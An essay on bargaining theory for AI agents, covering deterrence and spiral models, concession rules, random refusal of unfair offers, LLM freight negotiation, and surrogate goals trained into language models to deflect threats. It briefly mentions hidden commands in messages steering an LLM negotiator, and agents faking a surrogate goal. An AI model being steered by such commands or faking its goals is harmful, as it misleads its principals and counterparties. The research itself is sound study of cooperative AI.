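Whether firmness or concession prevents a conflict depends on what the opponent wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and doubts that the defender will resist. A concession confirms the doubt and leads to further demands. In the spiral model, the opponent mainly wants to be safe. It mistakes firmness for preparation to attack and escalates in response, which frightens the defender into doing the same. *Jervis war and misperception*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, associates the deterrence model with the Second World War and the spiral model with the First.

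According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain war by a mistaken belief about what will make the other side comply. In one, a state wrongly expects a concession to satisfy an aggressor, and in the other, a state wrongly expects threats to subdue a frightened neighbour. In the handout's account, often one of the two policies would work while the other would make things worse.

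A spiral can begin without hostile intent. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, gives the security dilemma as one cause, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself also threaten others. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that without a higher authority, even states satisfied with what they have struggle to reach shared goals. Companies can usually go to court, but suing over a small cross-border contract may cost so much that they effectively have no higher authority to turn to either.

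Suppose a supplier's agent demands payment in advance after the buyer's agent has paid two invoices late. The supplier may fear not being paid, or it may be using the late payments as an excuse to extract better terms. The demand came after the late payments, which is some evidence of fear. A demand that stays fixed also suggests fear, while one that grows each time the buyer agrees suggests greed.

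The buyer's agent can learn more by offering to put the money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until delivery. This protects the supplier without giving it anything extra. A frightened supplier has good reason to accept, while one that wanted the cash early will probably object. Similarly, Jervis argues that when defensive weapons differ visibly from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and they can infer something about its intentions from the weapons it chooses.

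If the agent still cannot tell whether its opponent is frightened or greedy, it should compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that standing firm against a frightened opponent leads to a conflict and a loss of 50, conceding to a greedy one leads to further demands and a loss of 20, and the right response loses nothing. If *g* is the probability that the opponent is greedy, the average loss is 20*g* from conceding and 50(1 − *g*) from standing firm. Conceding is better if *g* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the two losses were swapped, this threshold would fall to about 29 per cent.

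### Osgood's graduated concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to escape a spiral without betting everything on the opponent's good faith. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), written about the nuclear arms race, he suggested that one side should make a series of small concessions on its own initiative. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The side announces each concession in advance and explains that it is part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension.
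2. It invites the opponent to respond in kind but does not make the concession depend on a promise to do so.
3. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a form the opponent can check.
4. It keeps each step small enough that it could still defend itself if the opponent took advantage.
5. It makes larger concessions if the opponent reciprocates, and resists firmly if the opponent tries to exploit them.

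Announcing the plan beforehand makes it harder for the opponent to dismiss a concession as weakness or a trick. The opponent's replies also help the agent judge which of Jervis's models applies. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be frightened or greedy, and expects a frightened opponent to return a small concession 80 per cent of the time and a greedy one 20 per cent. After one returned concession, the probability that the opponent is frightened rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and after two it reaches 94 per cent. If the opponent does not return the first concession, the probability falls to 20 per cent. If the agent loses 2 with each concession, it can test the opponent at little loss before deciding whether to risk 50.

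A greedy opponent that recognises the procedure may return several small concessions to win a large one, so its earlier replies are weaker evidence that it will reciprocate when the next concession is larger. An agent can limit the damage by increasing its concessions slowly and never making one whose loss it could not bear if the opponent gave nothing back.

The best-known example began in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. By August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described the episode as a trial of this kind of strategy. It's hard to say how much the unilateral step contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier and they had been negotiating a test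 ban for years.

### Does backing down damage a reputation?

The main objection to conceding whenever conflict would be worse is that opponents can exploit the rule by making further demands. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether others remember a concession and act on it, which political scientists have debated for decades.

In *What causes credibility?*, Press used American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. Press found that its credibility grew, even though leaders fear that backing down makes later threats less believable. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations, but they judged Soviet threats by Soviet power and the interests at stake.

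Jonathan Mercer offers a psychological explanation for why reputations for weakness might not form. He argues that people tend to attribute an opponent's backing down to circumstances, so they do not expect the opponent to back down again when circumstances change. They are more likely to see firmness as part of the opponent's character.

Later research has found that backing down does have a downside. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo report that countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge as countries that stood firm or fought. The effect was strongest with the same opponent, but it also appeared with other countries and lasted after a change of leader.

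Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think sceptics such as Press look for the effects of reputation at the wrong stage. Once a crisis has begun, leaders have fresh evidence from diplomacy and troop movements, so they have less need to discuss the past. Reputation matters more beforehand, when a leader is deciding whether to start a crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. Past behaviour can also influence leaders who don't mention it, by shaping their view of how much an opponent cares.

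Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo were criticising work by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who replies in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that she had tested the narrower claim that failing to act on one threat makes the next one ineffective. Both findings can be true, because a country that backs down may invite more challenges and still be able to make a convincing threat when its vital interests are at stake.

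*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, reports growing agreement that reputation matters under some conditions, but also that researchers still cannot fully explain how observers draw their conclusions. The doubling may also overstate the effect of conceding, because countries that give in may be weak in ways that would have attracted challenges anyway.

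None of this research was about AI agents. Mercer's explanation depends on a habit of human judgement that an AI opponent may not share, especially one that can search a complete record of earlier negotiations.

### When a concession is safe

Conceding may still be the better choice even if it invites further demands. Suppose that an agent loses *C* by conceding and would lose *H* on average by refusing, and that each concession leads to *m* further demands of the same size, all of which the agent also meets. The total loss from conceding is then *C* + *mC* + *m*²*C* + …, which equals *C*/(1 − *m*) as long as *m* is below 1. Conceding is better if this total is less than *H*, which means *m* must be less than 1 − *C*/*H*. This comparison favors refusing, because it assumes that a single refusal would end all later demands.

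With *C* = 10 and *H* = 50, the agent loses less by conceding if each concession leads to fewer than 0.8 further demands. Suppose its only opponent would make another demand one time in ten after a refusal, and a concession doubles this to one in five, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figure would suggest. The total loss from conceding is then 12.5, far less than 50. So conceding can be better than fighting even when it damages the agent's reputation.

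The agent can tolerate fewer repeats when the demand is larger. If the opponent demands 40 and the agent would still lose 50 by refusing, the limit on *m* drops from 0.8 to 0.2. A repeat is less likely when the two sides will not deal with each other again, or when the opponent was frightened and the concession removes its reason for fear.

The concession must also not strengthen the opponent for the next round. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where control of the territory affected each side's future bargaining power. If every concession allows the opponent to demand twice as much next time, the limit on *m* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. An AI agent can usually give up a small sum of money without this effect. Revealing a password, a customer list or the highest price its principal would pay is much more dangerous, because the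 opponent can use that information in every later negotiation.

Finally, few others should be able to learn of the concession. Suppose the original opponent has a 20 per cent chance of returning, and each observer has a 1 per cent chance of making a similar demand. With 60 observers, *m* reaches 0.8 and conceding is no longer worthwhile. With 80, *m* reaches 1 and the expected number of demands has no limit, which makes the case for refusing threats in order to deter them much stronger.

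This condition is probably the hardest for AI agents to meet. The two sides can keep a settlement confidential, but anyone who rents the same model can test whether it gives way. A principal can make such tests less useful by giving its own agent private instructions about the losses a conflict would bring, so that testing another copy does not reveal when this agent will give way.

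## The case for conceding part of the way by rule

An agent facing a demand for $80 out of $100 can offer $40, wait for a reply and then concede more, rather than paying in full or fighting. On this view, a designer should fix in advance when the agent concedes and by how much. Under a good rule, the agent reaches agreement often enough to keep conflict rare, and an opponent who knows the rule gains little from extreme demands. The agent then has less need to hide its policy from opponents who can test the model.

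### Zeuthen's rule and the Nash solution

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had wage bargaining in mind, proposed a rule for which side should concede next. The rule divides each side's loss from accepting the other's current offer by its loss if the talks broke down, and the side with the lower result concedes.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A demands 8 and B demands 6.

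1. B's demand leaves 4 for A. Accepting it would cost A 8 − 4 = 4, and a breakdown would cost A 8, so A's figure is 4/8, or 0.50.
2. A's demand leaves 2 for B. Accepting it would cost B 6 − 2 = 4, and a breakdown would cost B 6, so B's figure is 4/6, or about 0.67.
3. A's figure is lower, so A moves.

Each figure is again the *C*/*D* threshold, the highest risk of breakdown at which holding out still makes sense. A can tolerate a 50 per cent risk and B a 67 per cent risk. A is the weaker party here because it has asked for more and so has more to lose.

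A should lower its demand just enough to raise its own figure above B's, which here means going below 6. At 5.9, A's figure is 0.322 and B's is 0.317, so B moves next, to 5.8. They continue in small steps until each demands 5.

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected this process to a formula for a fair split. As Bishop (1964) summarises the result in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, Zeuthen's theory leads to the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. A's first proposal has a product of 8 × 2 = 16, and B's has 4 × 6 = 24. Algebra shows that the side with the lower Zeuthen figure always has the proposal with the smaller product. Each concession therefore replaces whichever proposal has the smaller product, and the process stops at the largest product available, 5 × 5 = 25.

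This is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of what each side gains over its disagreement outcome. If A could get 2 elsewhere, the product would be (*a* − 2)(10 − *a*), where *a* is A's share, and it would be largest when A gets 6. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the formula from three main conditions. No other available agreement should be better for both sides, removing options the sides would not have chosen should not change the agreement, and sides in identical positions should gain equally.

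Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which does not always maximise their total. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money, and Bill gives up a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56 and a total of 18. When he gives it up, he gains 12 and Jack 5, which raises the product to 60 but lowers the total to 17. With money, they could choose the trade with the highest total and split the gain equally.

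Zeuthen's rule is hard to exploit when both sides know the payoffs. If B demands 9 and A asks for 8, A's figure is 0.88 and B's is 0.78, so B, whose figure is lower, has to concede. A would never go below 5, because an even split gives the largest product of the two payoffs. But the rule cannot prevent a breakdown. If B demands 6 and never moves, A stops at 5.9 and there is no deal.

Saraydar (1965) objects in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining* that bargainers who follow the rule over many rounds "almost perversely ignore" earlier offers. After B has made five small concessions, A has good reason to expect a sixth, but under the rule A compares only total surrender with breakdown. The rule is therefore easier to defend as a convention for two agents to adopt than as an account of what a shrewd bargainer would do.

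### Schedules based on time and reciprocity

Zeuthen's rule requires each side to know what the other would lose, and companies usually keep that secret. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, designed rules for software agents that have information only about their own limits. Their test case was a British Telecom process in which agents for different departments negotiated over the work needed to give a customer a quote.

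The simplest rules depend on the clock. In a basic version, a buyer with *T* rounds to reach a deal makes this offer in round *t*:

offer = opening price + (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*) × (limit − opening price)

The number *β* sets the shape of the schedule. A buyer who starts at $40, will pay up to $100 and has ten rounds offers $55 by the fifth round if *β* is 0.5, $70 if *β* is 1 and $82 if *β* is 2. Faratin and colleagues call schedules with *β* below 1 "Boulware" and those with *β* above 1 "Conceder".

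All these schedules reach $100 at the deadline, so a seller who knows the schedule can wait and collect the full amount. Reciprocal rules remove this reward for waiting because the agent copies the opponent's recent concessions, in dollars or as a percentage, and gives nothing to an opponent that does not move. Copying percentages makes the seller concede more dollars than the buyer, because the seller's price is higher. If a buyer at $50 and a seller at $100 each concede 10 per cent, the buyer moves $5 and the seller $10. In simulations, Faratin and colleagues found that buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers, and they attributed part of the difference to this arithmetic.

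When deadlines were long, agents that conceded at a roughly steady rate did best on average, followed closely by the reciprocal ones. Boulware agents got excellent terms when they reached a deal, but they made far fewer deals. Conceders did worst, except when the experimenters penalized each message, and then they did better than the Boulware agents.

Two agents that only copy each other can deadlock, each waiting for the other to move. Generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed in 1992, avoids this in repeated dilemmas by sometimes cooperating with an opponent that has just defected. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) adapts it to haggling between freight brokers, who arrange shipments, and carriers, who drive the trucks. The broker matches the carrier's last concession in dollars.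 If that concession was less than 5 per cent of the amount the broker can still concede, the broker has a 30 per cent chance of conceding 15 per cent of that amount.

An opponent can calculate how much it gains from this generosity. A carrier that never moves gains an average of 4.5 per cent of the remaining room each round, or about 37 per cent of the original room over ten rounds. In simulation, the rule closed 26.1 per cent of negotiations with hardline carriers, more than any of the other four formulas tested. It closed only 6.5 per cent with carriers that opened very high and then conceded slowly, because it copied their tiny concessions.

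### Refusing unfair offers at random

Some negotiations allow only one offer. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that accepts anything will receive very low offers. One that refuses everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who offers $4.99, believing it is fair.

Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests that the responder should refuse unfair offers only some of the time. If the responder considers $5 fair and the proposer would keep $7, it accepts with a probability just below 5/7, or 71 per cent. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to offer an even split. In general, the responder divides its idea of the proposer's fair share by what the proposer is trying to keep, and accepts a little less often than that. Yudkowsky's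 version raises the fraction to the power of 1.01, with these results:

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

This works for the same reason that refusing threats often enough deters them. Most moderately unfair deals still go through, but the proposer gains nothing by being greedy. A proposer can also use this approach against a responder that refuses anything below $9. If the proposer offers $9 at most about 55 per cent of the time, the responder does not profit from being stubborn.

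People refuse more often than this. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers, so proposers who offered $3 averaged $3.15. Yudkowsky thinks refusing this often may make sense when some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, but a few accept it 90 per cent of the time, which gives $6.30. If proposers cannot tell which responders are soft, and more than one in 14 are, offering $3 earns more than offering $5. A designer whose agent will work among softer agents therefore needs a larger margin than the table allows.

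As with repeated bluffs, the agent has to remember what it has refused. Otherwise, a proposer that can repeat a refused $3 offer once will get it accepted 92 per cent of the time and average about $6.40.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

All of this assumes a particular idea of fairness, and reasonable people hold different ones. Suppose agents for two companies, A and B, are dividing ten hours on a shared machine, and A can use at most six. The Nash solution gives each company five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could get, which is six hours for A and ten for B, so A gets 3.75 hours and B gets 6.25. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that such disagreements can make cooperation fail even when both sides know all the payoffs.

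In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested this with agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Impartial principles can justify Bach for its higher total, Stravinsky for its more equal split, or a coin toss between the two because it maximises the product of the players' average gains.

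The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs generally cooperated. In games like the concert one, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same principle and sharply between agents with different ones. In a more complex coin-collecting game, some agents mistook an opponent's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

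Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles. When an agent noticed its opponent following a different principle from the list, it picked again at random from the list, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of the principles. In the concert game, coordination failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. But a flexible agent ends up following whichever principle a rigid opponent insists on. The player who prefers Bach gets 2 instead of 4 if they accept either principle and the other player accepts only equality. More flexibility reduces breakdowns but increases exploitation, and the researchers regard this trade-off as fundamental.

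Random refusal settles the trade-off differently, by accepting some breakdowns in exchange for protection. In the machine example, if B proposes to keep 6.25 hours, A accepts just under 80 per cent of the time. If A proposes five hours each, B accepts just under 75 per cent of the time. Two honest agents would lose between a fifth and a quarter of their deals, but they have some incentive to narrow the gap. If B proposes to keep 5.6 hours instead of 6.25, A accepts about 89 per cent of the time. B still averages about five hours, and A's average rises from 3 hours to 3.9.

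### False claims about one's own limits

Rules that depend on payoffs reward lying about them. In the division of 10, suppose A falsely claims that it could get 4 elsewhere. A's apparent loss from a breakdown falls from 8 to 4, its Zeuthen figure rises from 0.50 to 1, and B has to concede instead. The Nash solution then gives A 7 instead of 5. If both sides claim to have alternatives worth 6, no division satisfies both claims, and they lose a deal that would have suited them both.

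Random refusal has the same weakness. In Yudkowsky's example, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. An offer of $5,300 would give the owner a gain of $300 and the buyer $2,700, so the owner should accept it a little less than 56 per cent of the time. But if the buyer convinces the owner that the car is worth only $5,600 to him, the offer looks like an even split and the owner always accepts. Conversely, an owner who wrongly suspects the buyer of hiding a large gain will refuse some fair offers and lose those sales.

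Yudkowsky cites a proof by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that any bargaining solution that gives the parties no reason to misstate their preferences must leave some possible mutual gains unused. Agents can reduce this waste by relying on figures the other side can check, such as a market price or a competitor's written offer, and by ignoring alternatives that nobody can document.

### Leaving the numbers to a formula

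A language model told to accept 71 per cent of the time may not do so. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, report from earlier experiments that models have difficulty in games where good play is random, such as rock–paper–scissors. Newer models may be better at it, but designers need not rely on that, because an ordinary program can draw the random number and pass on the result. Sun and Li divided the work similarly in their traffic simulations. A language model judged which routes had gone well, and a fixed rule adjusted the probability of taking each one. When the model controlled everything, the traffic did not settle down.

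Some concession rules don't use a lottery. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal that an agent accept less than its fair share only if the opponent also gets less than its own fair share. Both sides then lose something for certain instead of risking the whole deal. For example, an agent that thinks 12 each is fair would refuse a split of 11 for itself and 13 for the opponent, but would accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. A supplier could apply this rule by agreeing to a low price on a smaller order, as long as the buyer could not get the rest on the same terms elsewhere.

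The freight system of Nguyen and colleagues goes further and uses a formula to calculate every offer, so the language model only puts the offers into words. The formula is the time-based schedule, except that *β* is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest price and its target. With a gap of 1 per cent, *β* is 3 and the broker concedes quickly, because there is little money to save. With a gap of 15 per cent, *β* is 0.2 and the broker concedes little until late.

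When market prices change during a negotiation, the formula can lower the broker's offer just after the broker decides it can pay more. Suppose the lowest price is $2,000, the target is $2,100 and the broker offers $2,013 in the third of ten rounds. If the target then rises to $2,200, the wider gap slows the schedule's concessions, and the formula gives an offer of $2,009 for the fourth round. A carrier might take the $4 reduction for bad faith. To prevent this, the system finds the point on the new schedule that matches or slightly exceeds its last offer and continues from there, in this case with $2,020. If it has already offered more than a new, lower target, it keeps its last offer.

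Nguyen and colleagues compared five formulas in 105,000 simulated negotiations over invented shipments. In the table below, savings are the part of the price range that the broker kept, and failed negotiations count as zero savings in the fourth column.

| Rule | Deals reached | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation | Withdrawn offers per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (*β* = 0.6) | 66.0% | 72% | 48% | 7 |
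| Steady (*β* = 1) | 68.4% | 69% | 47% | 17 |
| Conceder (*β* = 2) | 72.3% | 64% | 46% | 26 |
| Generous tit for tat | 66.5% | 70% | 46% | 0 |
| Adaptive freight formula | 65.1% | 69% | 45% | 0 |

The adaptive formula saves the least per negotiation, though the differences are small. Its advantages are that it never withdraws an offer and that it concedes faster when a deal is worth less. The value of never withdrawing offers is hard to judge from the simulation, because no carrier gave a withdrawn offer as a reason for walking away.

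The researchers also let a small language model, with 20 billion parameters, set prices by itself. It reached deals in 69.6 per cent of negotiations, against 64.4 per cent for the formula, but saved less on each deal, so the two saved almost the same amount per negotiation. The model's instructions did not forbid withdrawing offers, and it did so an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. A stronger model might have bargained better. The formula never processes the carrier's messages, so, like Schelling's messenger with fixed instructions, it cannot be talked into a concession, and hidden commands in a message cannot change its prices.

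The language model did much better against hardline carriers, closing 32.9 per cent of those negotiations compared with 4.4 per cent for the formula. This was partly because the model could offer up to the top of the price range, while the formula could not exceed its target, which started halfway up. Hardliners left if the broker had not reached 60 per cent of the range by the eighth round, so the formula could seldom satisfy them unless its target rose. When language models played the carriers, even those told to be hardliners accepted a deal with the formula 52.9 per cent of the time.

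## The case for making failed bargains less harmful

A good concession rule makes breakdowns rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Other researchers assume that agents will sometimes fail to agree, and look for ways to make the failure less damaging. They think an agent should keep the demands it would have made anyway, but that the consequences should be different when two demands clash or someone carries out a threat.

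*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves every side at least as well off as before. The improvement is safe if this holds no matter how the agents would have bargained, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. If both commissions send an army, the countries go to war. The parliaments can instead tell the commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure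 as before, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will make it in the same way. A commission that would have backed down still does, and if neither backs down, the two leaders clash in the desert but nobody dies.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. It is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that opponents will threaten it instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed such goals at the Center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. The Center is a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.

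*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed.

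Suppose the gains and losses are the same as in the earlier deterrence example, and Bob's agent gives in to 30 per cent of threats of each kind. The table shows the results, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Threat to run ads | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (30%) | 10 and −10 | 10 and −10 |
| Agent refuses and Alice follows through (70%) | −2 and −50 | −2 and 0 |
| Average | 1.6 and −38 | 1.6 and −3 |

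The surrogate goal only removes Bob's loss of 50. It doesn't shift bargaining power to either side, because Alice is as likely as before to get what she wants and loses the same amount from a refusal.

Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, though. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If a threat to burn 1.9 works as well as a threat to spend 2 on ads, Alice's average gain rises from 1.60 to 1.67, and both sides benefit. Bob could also make his agent firmer against ordinary threats. But if an opponent ignored the surrogate goal and threatened the business, the firmer agent would be more likely to refuse, and Bob would be more likely to suffer the loss of 50.

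The surrogate goal should be unrelated to the principal's real goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that if the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both the surrogate goal and the real ones. Even when the goals are unrelated, an opponent who wants to make the largest possible threat may target both. A surrogate goal is therefore probably safer if threats against it can be made gradually larger without limit. Preventing money from being burned is one such goal, because an opponent who wants a bigger threat can threaten to burn more.

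### Simulated conflict

Often both sides are competing for the same thing and neither is clearly the threatener. They can then agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a fight and honour the result.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100. A would win a real fight 70 per cent of the time, and each would lose 15 by fighting, so a fight is worth 55 to A and 15 to B. A demands 80, B demands 40, and neither will move. If they instead run an accurate simulation of the fight and give the winner the prize, A averages 70 and B averages 30. Each is better off by 15, and A's chance of winning is still 70 per cent.

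The agreement preserves bargaining power only if both sides keep their old demands. When failure meant a real fight, any split that gave A between 55 and 85 was better for both than fighting. The simulation would give A 70 and B 30 on average. If they bargained with that in mind, A would refuse anything below 70 and B anything below 30, so they could agree only on 70–30. A 60–40 deal that suited both sides before would now fail. They must therefore also commit to bargaining as if failure still meant a real fight. If A would have accepted 60 before, it must accept 60 now, even though it expects more from the simulation.

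*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to avoid relying on that restraint: failure stays just as painful for the two sides, but nothing is wasted. In the paper's version of chicken, a crash gives each driver −9 and two swerves give each 3. If one driver dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1 respectively. Instead of driving, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and binding commitments turn the words into payoffs. If both write "dare", they both swerve in reality, for a total of 6, but pay 24 to an outside investor. That leaves each with −9, as a crash would.

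The investor buys the right to this payment of 24 before the game. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Each player receives half the price whatever happens, so neither has a new reason to dare. The investor is making a bet and may lose money. The scheme works only if the players can afford the 24, and many harms have no price that an investor could collect.

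### Why changing an agent's demands can backfire

Developers could try to reduce conflict by training agents to ask for less, but DiGiovanni argues that this can make the agents easier to exploit, and that training them to ask for more can cause conflict through incompatible demands.

An agent that demands 60 per cent reaches agreement with any opponent that demands 40 or less. If its developer cuts the demand to 50, the agent can also agree with opponents that demand 50, but an opponent that would have settled for 40 can now take 50. If the developer raises the demand to 70, the agent gets more from opponents that ask for 30 but clashes with those that ask for 40. Simulated conflict changes only what happens in a clash, so the existing agreements stay the same.

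The developer also needs less information and does not have to choose a principle of fairness that the other side may not share. If Bob paid Alice to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him and how his agent would respond. He can adopt a surrogate goal without either estimate.

### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal works only if the agent gives in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones. If Bob's agent gave in to 30 per cent of ordinary threats but only 20 per cent of threats to burn money, Alice would average 1.6 from the ads and 0.4 from burning money, so she would go back to the ads. If it gave in to 40 per cent of threats to burn money, she would average 2.8 from them, and Bob would lose his market more often. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tried to make language models give in to both kinds of threat at the same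 rate, while changing nothing else about their behaviour.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat that an agent should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

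In early trials, some models never gave in to anything, which would have made matching trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers dealt with both problems by instructing the models to give in to highly effective threats and never to pointless ones. They then sampled 20 answers per threat to estimate the probability of giving in.

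The simplest of their four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another method used scaffolding, which here means a program that calls the model up to three times in separate conversations:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the opponent would otherwise have made.
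3. The model responds to the rewritten threat, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be more inclined to refuse. In a variant of this method, a model with extra training did the rewriting. The remaining method used fine-tuning (further training on examples) to make a model answer surrogate threats directly, as it had answered ordinary ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own earlier answers worked better than using answers from the stronger GPT-4.

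Fine-tuning matched the probabilities best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left the models' responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and generally did not make the models more likely to give in to pointless ones.

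An agent with this surrogate goal might also try to stop anyone from burning money, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers looked for such side effects in 1,216 scenarios without threats. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning shifted them by about 9. The simple prompt shifted them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not.

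Fine-tuning and the three-step method made little or no difference to scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not hurt GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

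These models are now old, and the test was simpler than real bargaining. The agents could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. Outside the test, Bob's agent might answer negative ads with positive ones, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

The opponents in the study also did not choose which threat to make, and small errors could affect that choice. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to surrogate threats 27 per cent of the time instead of 30. Alice then averages 1.24 by threatening to burn 2, compared with 1.6 by threatening to run the ads. She would switch to the harmless threat only if threatening to burn about 1.5 made the agent give in as often as threatening to burn 2.

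### Whether opponents would believe in the goal

Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money. She has reason to doubt it, because Bob would benefit from faking the surrogate goal. His agent could then attract harmless threats and refuse them all.

If Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal is fake, she expects the agent to give in 27 per cent of the time, the same as with the imperfectly trained agent. Bob could compensate her for the risk by letting a threat to burn 1.5 count as much as a threat to spend 2 on ads. DiGiovanni suggests this kind of discount for surrogate goals that are not perfectly credible.

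Making a surrogate goal more attractive to threaten can weaken the target's bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a target that does not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener. If the two threats are equally attractive on average, the threatener aims at the surrogate goal half the time. Making the surrogate goal more attractive by two standard deviations raises this to 92 per cent, but it also makes the target's loss of bargaining power about 3.6 times as large. The target cannot keep that loss tiny and still be confident of deflecting the threat. Surrogate goals therefore leave bargaining power exactly unchanged only when the target knows how attractive each threat is to the threatener. Accepting the loss may still be worthwhile if it avoids enough harm.

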